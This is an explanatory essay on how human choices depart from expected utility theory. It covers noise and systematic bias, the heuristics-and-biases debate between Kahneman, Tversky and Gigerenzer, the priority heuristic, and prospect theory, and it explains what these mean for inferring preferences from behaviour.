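# Biases and heuristics: how human decisions depart from expected utility, and what that means for inferring preferences from behaviour

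## Expected utility and the two ways of departing from it

Decision theory is the study of how people should choose under uncertainty and how they actually do. Under expected utility theory, its standard account of good choice, a person should multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and take the option with the highest total. Neoclassical economists also use the theory to explain and predict choices, as Stefánsson notes in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*. But people's choices often depart from it, and many of the departures follow patterns. Anyone inferring what people value from their behaviour has to account for those patterns.

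About 28.8 million adults in the United States smoked cigarettes in 2022. Of these, 67.7% wanted to quit and 53.3% tried, but fewer than 10% succeeded, according to VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues in *Adult Smoking Cessation*. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes someone who smokes every day but regrets it and wishes to quit. A forecaster who predicted that she would smoke each day would nearly always be right, but could still be wrong about what she values. She may like smoking more than she admits, or something may push her choices away from what she wants, in the same direction every day. To tell which explanation is right, we first need an account of what it would mean to choose in line with one's wants.

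### Utility, probability and expected utility

Suppose a walker who thinks the chance of rain is 0.6 has to decide whether to take an umbrella. The utility of an outcome is a number that represents how much a person wants it. The walker's utilities are as follows.

| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 |
| Leave umbrella | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 |

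The expected utility of an act A is the sum, over its possible outcomes o, of the probability of each outcome given the act times its utility:

EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

Taking the umbrella has a utility of 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, which then changes the utilities to 4 for dry but encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free. The outcomes are still ranked in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so the walker should leave it. The theory therefore needs the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their ranking. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so adding 7 to every utility or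 doubling them all changes no decision.

Utility is also different from money. The expected value of a gamble is its average payout in money, and people often refuse to pay that much for it. Daniel Bernoulli explained why in 1738, using a lottery ticket that gives an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing and so has an expected value of 10,000 ducats. He argued that a rich man would be sensible to pay 9,000 for it and a pauper would not, because each extra ducat is worth less to someone who already has many.

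Suppose utility is the square root of a person's total wealth, one simple curve among many that flatten out as wealth grows. For someone who owns nothing but the ticket, its expected utility is half the square root of 20,000, or about 70.7. A sure 5,000 ducats has the same utility, so 5,000 is the ticket's certainty equivalent, the sure amount a person values as much as the gamble. For someone who already has a million ducats, the certainty equivalent is about 9,975, close to the expected value of 10,000. Economists call a person risk-averse when the certainty equivalent is below the expected value. Both people are risk-averse, the poorer one far more so. Neither is making a mistake, because expected utility theory predicts caution about money in anyone who values additional money less as their wealth grows.

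### Why these rules, and what they leave open

One argument for maximising expected utility appeals to the long run. By the law of large numbers, a person who takes the same gamble repeatedly will almost certainly get an average utility close to the gamble's expected utility. But most people choose a career or a spouse too few times for the average to matter. The argument also requires the repetitions to be independent, as they are in a casino. Repeated courses of antibiotics don't meet this requirement, because one failure makes the next more likely.

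The case for expected utility therefore depends mainly on a different argument, which starts from axioms, or conditions on a person's preferences. Three of these axioms matter most here.

Completeness requires that a person can compare any two options, either preferring one or being indifferent. This is easy to accept for two investment portfolios but harder for different kinds of goods. *Decision Theory* (2015), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty.

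Transitivity requires that someone who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, also finds C at least as good as A. The usual defence is the "money pump" argument. Someone who accepts the first two comparisons but strictly prefers A to C could start with A, swap it for B, swap B for C, and then pay a small sum to get A back. Each step accords with her preferences, but she ends up with what she started with, less the money.

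Independence means that a part two gambles share should not affect which one a person prefers. If she prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, she should also prefer a coin toss between Cardiff and staying at home to a coin toss between Bangkok and staying at home. Many people violate this principle when one of the options is a sure thing, even though it sounds harmless.

A fourth axiom, continuity, rules out any outcome so bad that a person would refuse every gamble containing it, however small its probability. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences among lotteries satisfy this axiom and these three exactly when some utility function exists such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The theorem also gives a way to measure utility. Suppose someone likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok more and Cardiff most, and is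 indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4.

In most of life, probabilities are not given in advance as they are in that lottery. In 1954, Leonard Savage proved that if a person's preferences among acts with uncertain results satisfy a somewhat longer list of axioms, they determine both a utility function and a single set of probabilities, which can be read as the person's beliefs. For example, someone who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails presumably thinks heads is more likely.

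The theorems link consistent preferences to expected utility, but they don't specify what a person should want. Someone may prefer giving to charity over lavish dinners, or another's life over her own, without violating any axiom. A smoker doesn't violate one either if she knows the risks and values the pleasure of cigarettes more than the years of life she is likely to lose. Because the theory permits so many preferences, a defender can often make seemingly inconsistent ones consistent by describing the options in more detail. If every choice could be accommodated this way, the theory would be useless as a standard.

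A person whose preferences obey the axioms chooses *as if* she were calculating expected utilities, but her mind need not contain any such numbers. Philosophers have pointed out that other representations, with different beliefs and a different rule of choice, would fit the same preferences. Even the "as if" claim is doubtful as a description of real people. Expected utility still has wide support as an account of how people should choose, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) reports that researchers no longer generally think it describes how people actually choose.

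### Noise

Some departures from the theory are just inconsistency from one occasion to the next. People who face a choice repeatedly often reverse themselves, and according to Strzalecki (2025), in *Stochastic Choice Theory*, the fraction of reversals is substantial whether days or only minutes separate the trials. A model of a real chooser thus has to give probabilities of choice. The most common one is the softmax rule, under which the probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its expected utility:

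P(choose A) = exp(α × EU(A)) / Σ exp(α × EU(B)), where the sum runs over every available option B, including A.

α controls how noisy the choice is. At α = 0 the person picks at random, and as α grows without limit, the probability that she picks the best option approaches 1. In the walker example, where taking the umbrella is worth 5 and leaving it is worth 4, the walker takes it 62% of the time at α = 0.5, 73% at α = 1, and over 99% at α = 5.

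Under this rule, people rarely make large errors. With α = 1, they still choose an option that is worse by 1 unit 27% of the time, but they choose one that is worse by 4 units less than 2% of the time. Doubling every utility has the same effect on the probabilities as doubling α, so we can infer only the product of α and the utilities from choices that fit the rule.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) recounts how economists and machine-learning researchers arrived at the softmax rule separately. The two groups interpret its randomness differently. In the economists' models, a person always picks the best option, and the choice looks random only because the observer cannot see everything that influences it. If those unseen influences follow a particular bell-like distribution, called the "extreme value" distribution, the result is exactly the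 softmax formula. In the machine-learning version, the agent gets a bonus for keeping its choices varied, which leads to the same formula. The "noise" in a softmax model can therefore represent the observer's ignorance as well as the person's carelessness.

### Why a systematic departure does not average out

On either reading, noise has no consistent direction, so it averages out over enough observations. Suppose the smoker, on reflection, values not smoking 1 unit more than smoking on any given occasion, and let α be 1. If noise is the only reason she departs from this preference, she smokes on 27% of occasions. An observer who sees one occasion therefore has a 27% chance of seeing her smoke and drawing the wrong conclusion. The chance that she smokes more often than not is about 3% over ten occasions and practically zero over a thousand. The observer can also invert the softmax rule to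 recover the difference in utility. In a typical thousand occasions she refuses 731 times and smokes 269 times, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is 1.0, which is the true difference.

If a craving adds 3 units to how good smoking seems at the moment of choice, smoking leads by 2 and she lights up on 88% of occasions. An observer who allows only for noise does the same calculation with about 881 cigarettes and 119 refusals, and concludes that she values smoking 2 units *more* than not smoking. This estimate has the wrong sign, and observing ten thousand occasions would only make the observer more confident in it.

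The difference is whether the errors share a cause. Averaging works on independent errors, like the spins of a roulette wheel, but the craving is there every time, so its effects don't average out. Evans and colleagues object for this reason to methods that treat every human deviation as random. If someone repeatedly fails to choose what she prefers, such a method will count the failures as evidence that she does not prefer it.

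The example assumes that her considered view is what she really wants and that the craving is an intrusion, which an observer would not know. Someone else might say that the craving is part of what she wants, at least while it lasts, and a record of her cigarettes would look the same either way.

### Reading preferences off choices

Economists have long used a method called revealed preference, which infers a person's preferences from her choices. In its strictest form, to prefer an option just *is* to be disposed to choose it. Preferences are then automatically complete, since a person who must choose will choose something, and the daily smoker prefers smoking whatever she says about quitting. Most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a judgment that one option is better, which normally explains the choice but can differ from it. The method is still useful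 because it lets economists predict the effects of policies that nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily and has varied the tax too little to show what a lower one would do. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues inferred Danes' preferences from their car ownership and trading under the existing tax. They calculated that a lower tax on new cars with a higher one on petrol could leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. A forecast of car sales could be accurate even if economists were partly wrong about why people buy the cars they do, but the claim that most people would be better off depends much more on the assumption that their choices reflect what they want.

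How far that assumption fails depends on what drives the choices, and three sources of systematic departure are common. The first is false belief. The smoker might think her brand is nearly harmless, in which case her choice could be sensible given what she believes and still not serve what she wants. The second is inconsistency over time. She may sincerely plan every evening to stop the next day, and smoke again every morning. The third is limited attention, memory and computation, which may lead her to light up after coffee out of habit, without weighing outcomes at all. All three would produce the same behaviour, but they call for different conclusions about what she values.

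## What counts as a bias and what counts as a heuristic

A heuristic is a simple procedure for judging or choosing that ignores some of the available information or skips some of the computation, such as lighting a cigarette after coffee without weighing the outcomes. A bias is a systematic departure of judgments or choices from a stated norm, such as expected utility or the rules of probability. Identifying a bias therefore means comparing a set of answers with a standard, whatever procedure produced them. A heuristic can occur without a bias, and vice versa, although people often use the words together as if one implied the other.

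Suppose the walker from the umbrella example stops weighing utilities and takes the umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not. With the original utilities (5, 0 and 10), this rule always agrees with expected utility, because the umbrella is the better choice exactly when the chance of rain is above a half. The rule is a heuristic, and it produces no bias. With the changed utilities (4, 2 and 8), the umbrella is worth taking only when the chance of rain is above two thirds. A walker who keeps to the same rule now errs only by taking the umbrella too often, which is a bias.

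A bias can also exist without a heuristic. If years of advertising have misled the smoker about her brand, she will underestimate her risk every time, however well she reasons. Motives can also cause bias. The University of Pennsylvania's *A table of biases* pairs each bias with the norm it violates and a proposed explanation, and some of the explanations are not heuristics. These are five of its entries, with short notes added.

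| Bias | Norm | Proposed explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gambler's fallacy: expecting black after a run of red | Independence of the spins | Judging by resemblance |
| Neglect of priors: ignoring how common something is | Bayes's theorem | Judging by resemblance |
| Sunk cost effect: carrying on because of money already spent | Utility theory | A rule against waste |
| Wishful thinking | Beliefs should not depend on wants | Effect of desire on belief |
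| Dynamic inconsistency: plans that reverse with time | Consistent discounting | Attention to the short term, or diminishing sensitivity to time |

A single heuristic can produce several biases, and the same bias can have several possible causes, so we can't tell from a record of biased choices which procedure produced them.

### Answering an easier question

The modern use of both words comes mostly from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), they argued that people assess probabilities with a few simple procedures that are generally useful but sometimes lead to severe and systematic errors. They described three: judging by resemblance (representativeness), judging by how easily examples come to mind (availability), and adjusting from a starting number (anchoring).

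Tversky and Kahneman compared heuristics to the way people judge distance. The more sharply we see an object, the closer it seems. This works within any one scene, because distant objects look blurrier than near ones. But people overestimate distances when visibility is poor and underestimate them when it is good. Tversky and Kahneman studied errors of this kind partly because they show which cue a person is using. They also distinguished these errors from wishful thinking, since several persisted when the experimenters paid for correct answers.

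In *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, Kahneman (2002) gives a more exact account, developed with the psychologist Shane Frederick. In the process they called "attribute substitution", a person who has to assess one attribute of something instead assesses a related attribute that comes to mind more easily, and gives the result as the answer to the original question. In one study he cites, students reported how happy they were with their lives and how many dates they had had in the past month. The two answers were almost uncorrelated when the happiness question came first, but the correlation rose to 0.66 when the dating question came first. Apparently the dating question brought feelings about romance to mind, and the students reported those feelings as their happiness with their lives.

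A stricter test used a short sketch of a fictitious graduate student, Tom W., who was described as orderly, unsympathetic and fond of corny puns. One group ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. A second group estimated how many students each field had. A third group, of psychology graduate students, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be in each. The researchers had written the sketch to fit the smaller fields, so the correlation between resemblance and estimated size was −0.65. They told the third group that the sketch came from personality tests of doubtful validity that Tom had taken in high school. With such weak evidence, the likelihood rankings should have favoured the larger fields, but they matched the resemblance rankings almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97.

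The definition covers many substitutions that nobody had listed in 1974, but it excludes anchoring, because a starting number influences the answer without replacing the question. It also separates the heuristic from the bias more clearly. People judging distance on a hazy day know that it is hazy and could allow for it, so Kahneman corrected the earlier suggestion that relying on blur inevitably leads to error. On his account, a judgment is biased only when an impression leaves something out and the person fails to correct it.

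Frederick studied the second failure with a puzzle. Someone buys a bat and a ball for $1.10, paying $1 more for the bat, and the task is to work out the price of the ball. The answer is 5 cents, but nearly everyone thinks of 10 cents first. Of 93 Princeton students, 47 got it wrong, presumably because they didn't check. People correct intuitive errors like this less often when they are short of time or doing a second task, and more often when they have had statistical training, at least if something in the problem reminds them of what they learned.

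### When ignoring information helps

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2018) complains that researchers interpreted deviations from rational choice theory as flaws in the human mind rather than in the theory. He and his colleagues study "fast and frugal" heuristics, which they specify fully enough to run on a computer. People can use one of them, "take-the-best", to guess which of two cities is larger. They go through the available cues, such as whether a city is a capital or has a team in the top football league, starting with the most reliable. They base their guess only on the first cue on which the cities differ.

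Gigerenzer judges heuristics by their "ecological rationality". A heuristic is ecologically rational if it serves a person's goals well in a particular environment, whether or not it satisfies the axioms of rational choice. By this standard, ignoring information can improve decisions as well as save effort.

In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared take-the-best with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that gives every cue a weight. They used 20 real data sets, with questions such as which of two schools had the higher dropout rate. They fitted both methods to half of each data set and tested them on the other half. On the first half, regression was right 77% of the time and take-the-best 75%. On the second half, take-the-best was right 71% of the time and regression 68%, even though take-the-best used an average of only 2.4 cues, compared with 7.7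 for regression.

The usual explanation is the bias–variance trade-off. When someone estimates a quantity from a limited sample, the average squared error has two parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias here is the gap between the truth and the average estimate over many samples, and variance measures how much the estimate changes from one sample to the next. Suppose restaurants in a town average 6 out of 10, and one of them has a true average of 7, with a standard deviation of 3 between meals. If a diner rates that restaurant by averaging the scores of four meals there, the estimate has no bias but a variance of 9/4, so its average squared error is 2.25. If the diner ignores those meals and assumes that every restaurant is a 6, the estimate has a bias of −1 and no variance, so its squared error is only 1. The two methods tie at nine meals, and with more meals than that, averaging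 the scores is more accurate.

Take-the-best can also outperform models that estimate many weights, because with a small sample those models fit noise as well as real patterns. The rule tends to do well when data are scarce or when one cue is much more informative than the rest. It loses its advantage when there is enough data to estimate the weights accurately.

This is a strong argument that simple rules can be good rules, but it doesn't show that people use them. Kahneman later called the evidence that they do "thin and contested", as Collins quotes in *Kahneman's optimistic view of the mind*. Much of the supporting research consists of simulations, which show only that a rule would work if someone followed it. The argument also applies only where there is a correct answer to predict, such as a city's population. We can't look up how much a smoker really values quitting.

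### The exchange of 1996

The two programmes came into direct conflict after Gigerenzer (1991) argued that most so-called cognitive illusions do not violate probability theory. Kahneman and Tversky answered in 1996, and Gigerenzer replied in the same issue of the journal.

Much of the argument concerned a fictional woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. In the original experiment, 89% of respondents ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so this ranking violates the conjunction rule, under which two things together can't be more probable than either one alone.

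Gigerenzer (1996) objected in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* that this norm was too narrow. Some statisticians hold that probability applies only to repeated events, and the question about Linda concerns a single case. In ordinary English, "probable" can also mean "plausible", and 20% to 50% of participants seem to have read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist". Someone who reads the options that way makes no mistake in judging the longer one more probable.

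Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, replied that most people do accept the conjunction rule for single cases. Nearly everyone agrees, for example, that a given person is less likely to die within a week than within a year. Most of their subjects also preferred to bet on Linda being a feminist bank teller rather than just a bank teller. Betting removes the ambiguity in "probable", but subjects could still read "bank teller" as "non-feminist bank teller".

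A new experiment by Kahneman and Tversky dealt better with that reading. They asked Stanford students how many of 1,000 women who fit Linda's description were bank tellers, and how many were bank tellers and active feminists. Of the students who answered both questions, 64% obeyed the conjunction rule. When separate groups answered one question each, the median answer was 13 to 20 for bank tellers and "more than 50" for feminist bank tellers. No student in those groups saw both descriptions, so a contrast between them can't explain the result. Gigerenzer objected that nobody in the separate groups had contradicted themselves. Kahneman and Tversky compared the design to a drug trial, which can show that one drug works better even though no patient takes both. The experiment is good evidence that people estimate by resemblance, but weaker evidence that they would stand by the inconsistency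 once they saw it, since most students who saw both questions avoided it.

Kahneman and Tversky disagreed with Gigerenzer less about the facts than the tone of their exchange suggested. Both sides accepted that asking for counts instead of probabilities often reduces errors. In a question about heart attacks, Kahneman and Tversky had found that 65% of people broke the conjunction rule when they estimated percentages, but only 25% did when they estimated numbers out of 100. They accused Gigerenzer of claiming that counts eliminate the errors. He denied this and pointed to his own models of when frequency judgments go wrong.

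Kahneman and Tversky did disagree with Gigerenzer about norms. They thought that a person's probabilities for single events should be coherent and match how often she turns out to be right, and they believed Gigerenzer rejected any such standard. *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky* argues that his position was milder, and that he objected to researchers assuming a norm without defending it.

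Gigerenzer also disagreed with Kahneman and Tversky about what counts as an explanation. He wrote that a researcher can credit representativeness if people neglect how common something is, and anchoring if they give it too much weight. He wanted models of the mental steps that predict when each result will occur. Kahneman and Tversky replied that a heuristic can be useful to researchers before anyone has such a model, since they can measure resemblance by asking people to rank it. The Tom W. experiment supports this reply, because the resemblance rankings matched the likelihood rankings when they could have differed. But resemblance rankings don't predict when people will override resemblance, so it was reasonable for Gigerenzer to ask for a model that does.

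### The priority heuristic

Gigerenzer, Eduard Brandstätter and Ralph Hertwig proposed a model of this kind for gambles in 2006. They called it the priority heuristic. For two gambles that can only win money, it has three steps, which *Beyond the Surface* also sets out:

1. Compare the minimum payoffs. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest payoff on offer, take the gamble with the higher minimum.
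2. Otherwise, compare the chances of getting the minimum. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the gamble with the lower chance.
3. Otherwise, take the gamble with the higher maximum.

In a choice between an 80% chance of 4,000 Israeli pounds and a sure 3,000, the minimum payoffs are 0 and 3,000. The gap of 3,000 is more than 400, a tenth of the largest payoff, so the rule stops at the first step and picks the sure 3,000.

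Dividing both chances of winning by four gives a 20% chance of 4,000 and a 25% chance of 3,000. Both minimums are 0, so the first step doesn't separate the gambles. The chances of getting 0 are 80% and 75%, which are too close for the second step to separate them. The third step leads to the gamble for 4,000.

In the 1970s, Kahneman and Tversky gave people two choices. In the first, 80% took a sure 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000. In the second, 65% took a 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000. Expected utility theory rules out making both majority choices. If winning nothing has utility 0, choosing the sure 3,000 means that U(3,000) > 0.8 × U(4,000). Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 × U(3,000) > 0.2 × U(4,000), so the same person should prefer the 25% chance of 3,000. The priority heuristic predicts both majority choices without assigning utilities or multiplying by probabilities.

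In tests by its inventors, the priority heuristic predicted majority choices better than several modifications of expected utility theory across four data sets with 260 problems. But it does badly on some very simple problems. Offered a sure $100 or a 99% chance of $900, someone following the rule would take the $100, because the minimums differ by more than $90, a tenth of the largest prize. Few people would choose that way. The rule has no adjustable parameters, so it can't explain why two people choose differently from the same pair of options.

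The rule has also failed tests of whether people follow its steps. Because the rule compares gambles on one feature at a time, a large advantage on one feature can never make up for a small disadvantage on another. *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice* reports that people seem to make such trade-offs when a choice is easy. They may still be using a heuristic, because three simple rules that allow trade-offs predicted choices well in the easy problems. One of these rules adds up each gamble's payoffs and ignores the probabilities. In another study that the paper discusses, people who chose the gamble with the higher expected value rarely reported calculating it.

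Correctly predicting people's choices is weak evidence that a model describes how they make them. *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice can mimic predictions of utility-stage models* describes a rule in which the chooser finds the feature on which two options differ most and picks whichever option is better on it. The rule doesn't involve computing utilities, but under many conditions it predicts the same choices as models that do.

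### How many rules the choices need

A small set of rules might be enough even if no single rule is. Seror (2026) tests this in *How Many Mechanisms?* with a library of eight simple rules. Three use only each gamble's worst, best or most likely payoff. Three others compare the gambles: "salience" follows the payoff comparison with the largest contrast, "regret" avoids the largest missed gain, and "disappointment" avoids the largest shortfall from the most likely payoff. The last two are "take the left option" and "take the right option".

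Seror matches each of a person's choices to a rule that would have recommended it, using the matching that concentrates the choices most heavily on a few rules. The score is the sum of the squared shares of choices matched to each rule. If one rule covers 80% of the choices and another covers 20%, the score is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and if one rule covers everything, it is 1. Together, the left and right rules can account for any set of choices, so even someone choosing at random scores at least 0.5.

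In the largest data set, 686 people made an average of 517 choices each. Nobody's choices fitted a single rule. The average score was 0.545, which was 0.028 higher than the 0.517 given by the left and right rules alone. Adding salience to those two rules recovered about 40% of the difference. Also adding the most likely payoff raised this to 71%, then regret raised it to 82% and the best payoff to 90%.

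So four rules capture nearly everything the whole library can, but that amount is small. In two other data sets the excess was only 0.006 and 0.015. In the largest data set, 61.5% of people had more concentrated choices than a standard model with distorted probabilities and random noise would produce. That share fell to 23% when Seror's simulations also varied which problems people faced. Seror claims only that the rules organise people's choices compactly, not that people use them.

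### Deciding whether a choice is biased

To call a choice biased, we need a norm to judge it by, but we don't need to know the procedure behind it. The verdict can depend on which norm we use. The diner who scores every restaurant 6 is biased if the norm is to be right on average about each restaurant, but does better than the one who averages four meals if the norm is to keep squared errors small.

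The departure must also be systematic, not random. The walker with the umbrella rule errs in only one direction, and this becomes clear over enough days when the chance of rain is between a half and two thirds.

Researchers most easily forget to ask whether the norm fits the problem the person actually faces. Gigerenzer (2001) argues that they should analyse the situation before constructing a norm, and that they rarely do. For example, an investor might always split her savings equally among 25 assets. Under standard portfolio theory, she should instead weight them by their expected returns and risks, so she departs from the theory in the same way every time. But she would have to estimate those returns and risks from past prices. Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared equal splitting with 14 optimising methods on seven data sets, and none of the methods was consistently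 better. They calculated that the standard method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat an equal split of 25 assets. Because the investor lacks the knowledge the theory assumes, her departure from it is poor evidence of a mistake.

In the gambles for 3,000 and 4,000 pounds, by contrast, the experimenters stated every probability, so anyone could apply expected utility to the exact problem they faced. By that norm, the common switch from the sure 3,000 to the chance of 4,000 is a bias, even if the people who make it would reject the norm on reflection.

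## Choices between gambles

In Kahneman and Tversky's *Prospect Theory* (1979), 80% of participants preferred a sure 3,000 pounds to an 80% chance of 4,000. When both chances of winning were divided by four, 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. This switch is one form of the Allais paradox, named after the economist Maurice Allais, who published the first examples in 1953.

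These choices conflict with the independence axiom. Imagine a game that has a 75% chance of ending with nothing and a 25% chance of continuing to the choice between a sure 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000. A player who has to commit in advance is choosing between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. The 75% chance of nothing is the same whichever she picks, so by the axiom it shouldn't affect her choice. Economists call the switch in preference the "common ratio effect" because both chances of winning shrink in the same ratio.

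Another form of the paradox changes an outcome that two options share. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) gave 156 money managers two choices between bets on how much the Dow Jones index would change by the next day's close.

| | Change below 30 | 30 to 35 | Above 35 | Chosen by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choice 1, safe | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | 68% |
| Choice 1, risky | $25,000 | $0 | $75,000 | 32% |
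| Choice 2, safe | $0 | $25,000 | $25,000 | 23% |
| Choice 2, risky | $0 | $0 | $75,000 | 77% |

The two choices differ only in the first column, where both options within each choice pay the same. Someone who obeys independence will therefore choose the safe option both times or the risky option both times. But 53% of the managers chose the safe option and then the risky one. Stanford students did much the same with bets on a football game, even though a random tenth of them were paid according to one of their choices.

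Daniel Ellsberg described a different problem in 1961. One urn holds equal numbers of red and green balls, and a second holds red and green balls in unknown proportions. People generally prefer to bet on the urn with known proportions, whichever colour wins. If someone prefers that urn for a bet on red, she must think the chance of drawing red from the unknown urn is below a half. If she also prefers it for a bet on green, she must think the same of green. But the two chances have to add up to 1, so no set of probabilities fits her choices, although Savage's theorem requires one.

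Tversky and Kahneman cite evidence that people often prefer betting on a subject they know well to betting on a chance device with a matched probability. Only the chance device has a clear probability, so the dislike of vague probabilities that Ellsberg's urns suggest can't be the whole explanation of how people choose between bets.

### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 to account for choices like these. The 1992 version, cumulative prospect theory, covers gambles with any number of outcomes and events with unknown probabilities. Prospect theory changes expected utility theory in two ways. People value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, rather than as levels of total wealth. They also multiply each value by a decision weight that can differ from the outcome's probability.

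The value function, v, gives the value of a gain or loss of x dollars. With the median parameters from the 1992 experiment, which had 25 graduate students as subjects, it is:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

The exponent of 0.88 makes each extra dollar matter slightly less the further it is from the reference point. The coefficient of 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain.

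Tversky and Kahneman argued that the difference in how people respond to gains and losses is far too large for wealth to explain. Someone who has $10,000 and whose utility is the square root of her total wealth will accept a coin toss that could lose her $100 if she could win a little over $100.50. Under cumulative prospect theory with the median parameters, she would accept only if she could win at least about $274.

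The weighting function, w, turns a probability p into a weight:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The median value of γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. When γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. When γ is lower, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller, which is called probability weighting. Changes in probability therefore affect the weight most near 0 and 1. Raising the chance of winning from 0.99 to 1 adds 0.088 to the weight, while raising it from 0.10 to 0.11 adds only 0.009.

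This accounts for the common ratio effect. With the median parameters, 3,000 pounds is worth 78% as much as 4,000. An 80% chance has a weight of only 0.61, which is well below 0.78, so the theory predicts that people will choose the sure 3,000. But a 20% chance has a weight of 0.26 and a 25% chance a weight of 0.29. The ratio between those weights is 0.90, which is more than 0.78, so it predicts that people will choose the chance of 4,000. In Ellsberg's problem, the theory attaches weights directly to events. Red and green can each get a weight of, say, 0.4 in the unknown urn, because the weights don't have to add up to 1.

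The 1979 version of prospect theory transformed each probability separately, which could give too much total weight to a gamble's many unlikely outcomes. A 1% chance has a weight of 0.055, so ten separate 1% chances of winning slightly less than $25 would have a total weight of 0.55, compared with 0.19 for a single 10% chance of $25. Under the theory, people would prefer the ten smaller prizes, although the single prize is plainly better. Kahneman and Tversky originally avoided this implication by assuming that people notice and discard options that are obviously worse.

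The 1992 version solves the problem by ranking the outcomes. The best gain gets the weight of its own probability. Each lesser gain gets the weight of doing at least that well minus the weight of doing better. Losses work the same way, starting from the worst. The total value of a gamble is then:

V = Σ π(x) × v(x), where π(x) is the decision weight of outcome x

Tversky and Kahneman illustrate this with a die. A player who rolls an even number wins that many dollars, and one who rolls an odd number pays that many. Each outcome has a probability of 1/6, or 0.167. The weight for winning $6 is w(1/6) = 0.239. For $4 it is w(1/3) − w(1/6) = 0.097, and for $2 it is w(1/2) − w(1/3) = 0.085. The weights for losing $5, $3 and $1 are 0.231, 0.119 and 0.105. The gains contribute 1.64 and the losses −3.08, for a total of −1.44, so the player is predicted to refuse the game even though it pays an average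 of 50 cents a roll.

### The fourfold pattern

We can use the same parameters to price a simple lottery ticket. For a 10% chance of $25, the weight is 0.186 and the value of $25 is 25^0.88 = 16.99, so the ticket's value is 3.17. A sure $3.70 has the same value, so the ticket's certainty equivalent is $3.70, well above its expected value of $2.50. For a 90% chance of $25, the weight is 0.712 and the certainty equivalent is about $17, well below the expected value of $22.50. Repeating both calculations for losses gives four different results in total.

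| | 10% chance | 90% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Winning $25 | Worth $3.70, more than $2.50: risk-seeking | Worth $17.00, less than $22.50: risk-averse |
| Losing $25 | As bad as losing $3.34, more than $2.50: risk-averse | As bad as losing $18.71, less than $22.50: risk-seeking |

This is the fourfold pattern. It would explain why the same person might buy both lottery tickets and insurance, and why someone facing a nearly certain loss might gamble to avoid it. The weights produce most of the pattern. If the person used the true probabilities and kept the curved value function, she would pay $1.83 for the 10% chance of winning and $22.18 for the 90% chance. Loss aversion doesn't affect the table, because it scales a risky loss and the matching sure loss by the same factor.

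An observer who assumed expected utility could mistake the way this person treats probabilities for an unusual taste in money. A utility curve that is steep between $3.70 and $17 and flatter elsewhere would fit both winning prices. But prospect theory predicts that both prices would be four times as high if the prize were $100. To fit those prices, the curve would have to be steep between $14.80 and $68 instead, so the two curves would imply different values for the step from $17 to $25.

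Prospect theory describes this pattern but does not explain its origin. Probability weighting may come from cognitive noise, which is imprecision in how the mind represents quantities. The pattern also appears in "mirror" tasks, which need the same calculations but involve no risk, so it may not be purely an attitude to risk.

### Framing

Because value depends on a reference point, a change of description can change a choice. Tversky and Kahneman published the best-known example in 1981. A disease is expected to kill 600 people, and the reader has to choose between two programmes. One version describes them in terms of lives saved:

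- 200 people will be saved.
- There is a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 people and a two-in-three chance of saving no one.

The other version describes the same programmes in terms of deaths:

- 400 people will die.
- There is a one-in-three chance that nobody will die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 people will die.

In the original study, 72% chose the certain programme when they read about lives saved, but only 22% when they read about deaths. Prospect theory can reproduce the switch if we apply the median parameters to lives. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth 38% as much as saving 600, while a 1/3 chance of saving 600 is worth 34% as much, so the certain programme looks better. Losing 400 for certain is 70% as bad as losing 600, while a 2/3 chance of losing 600 is only 56% as bad, so the gamble looks less bad.

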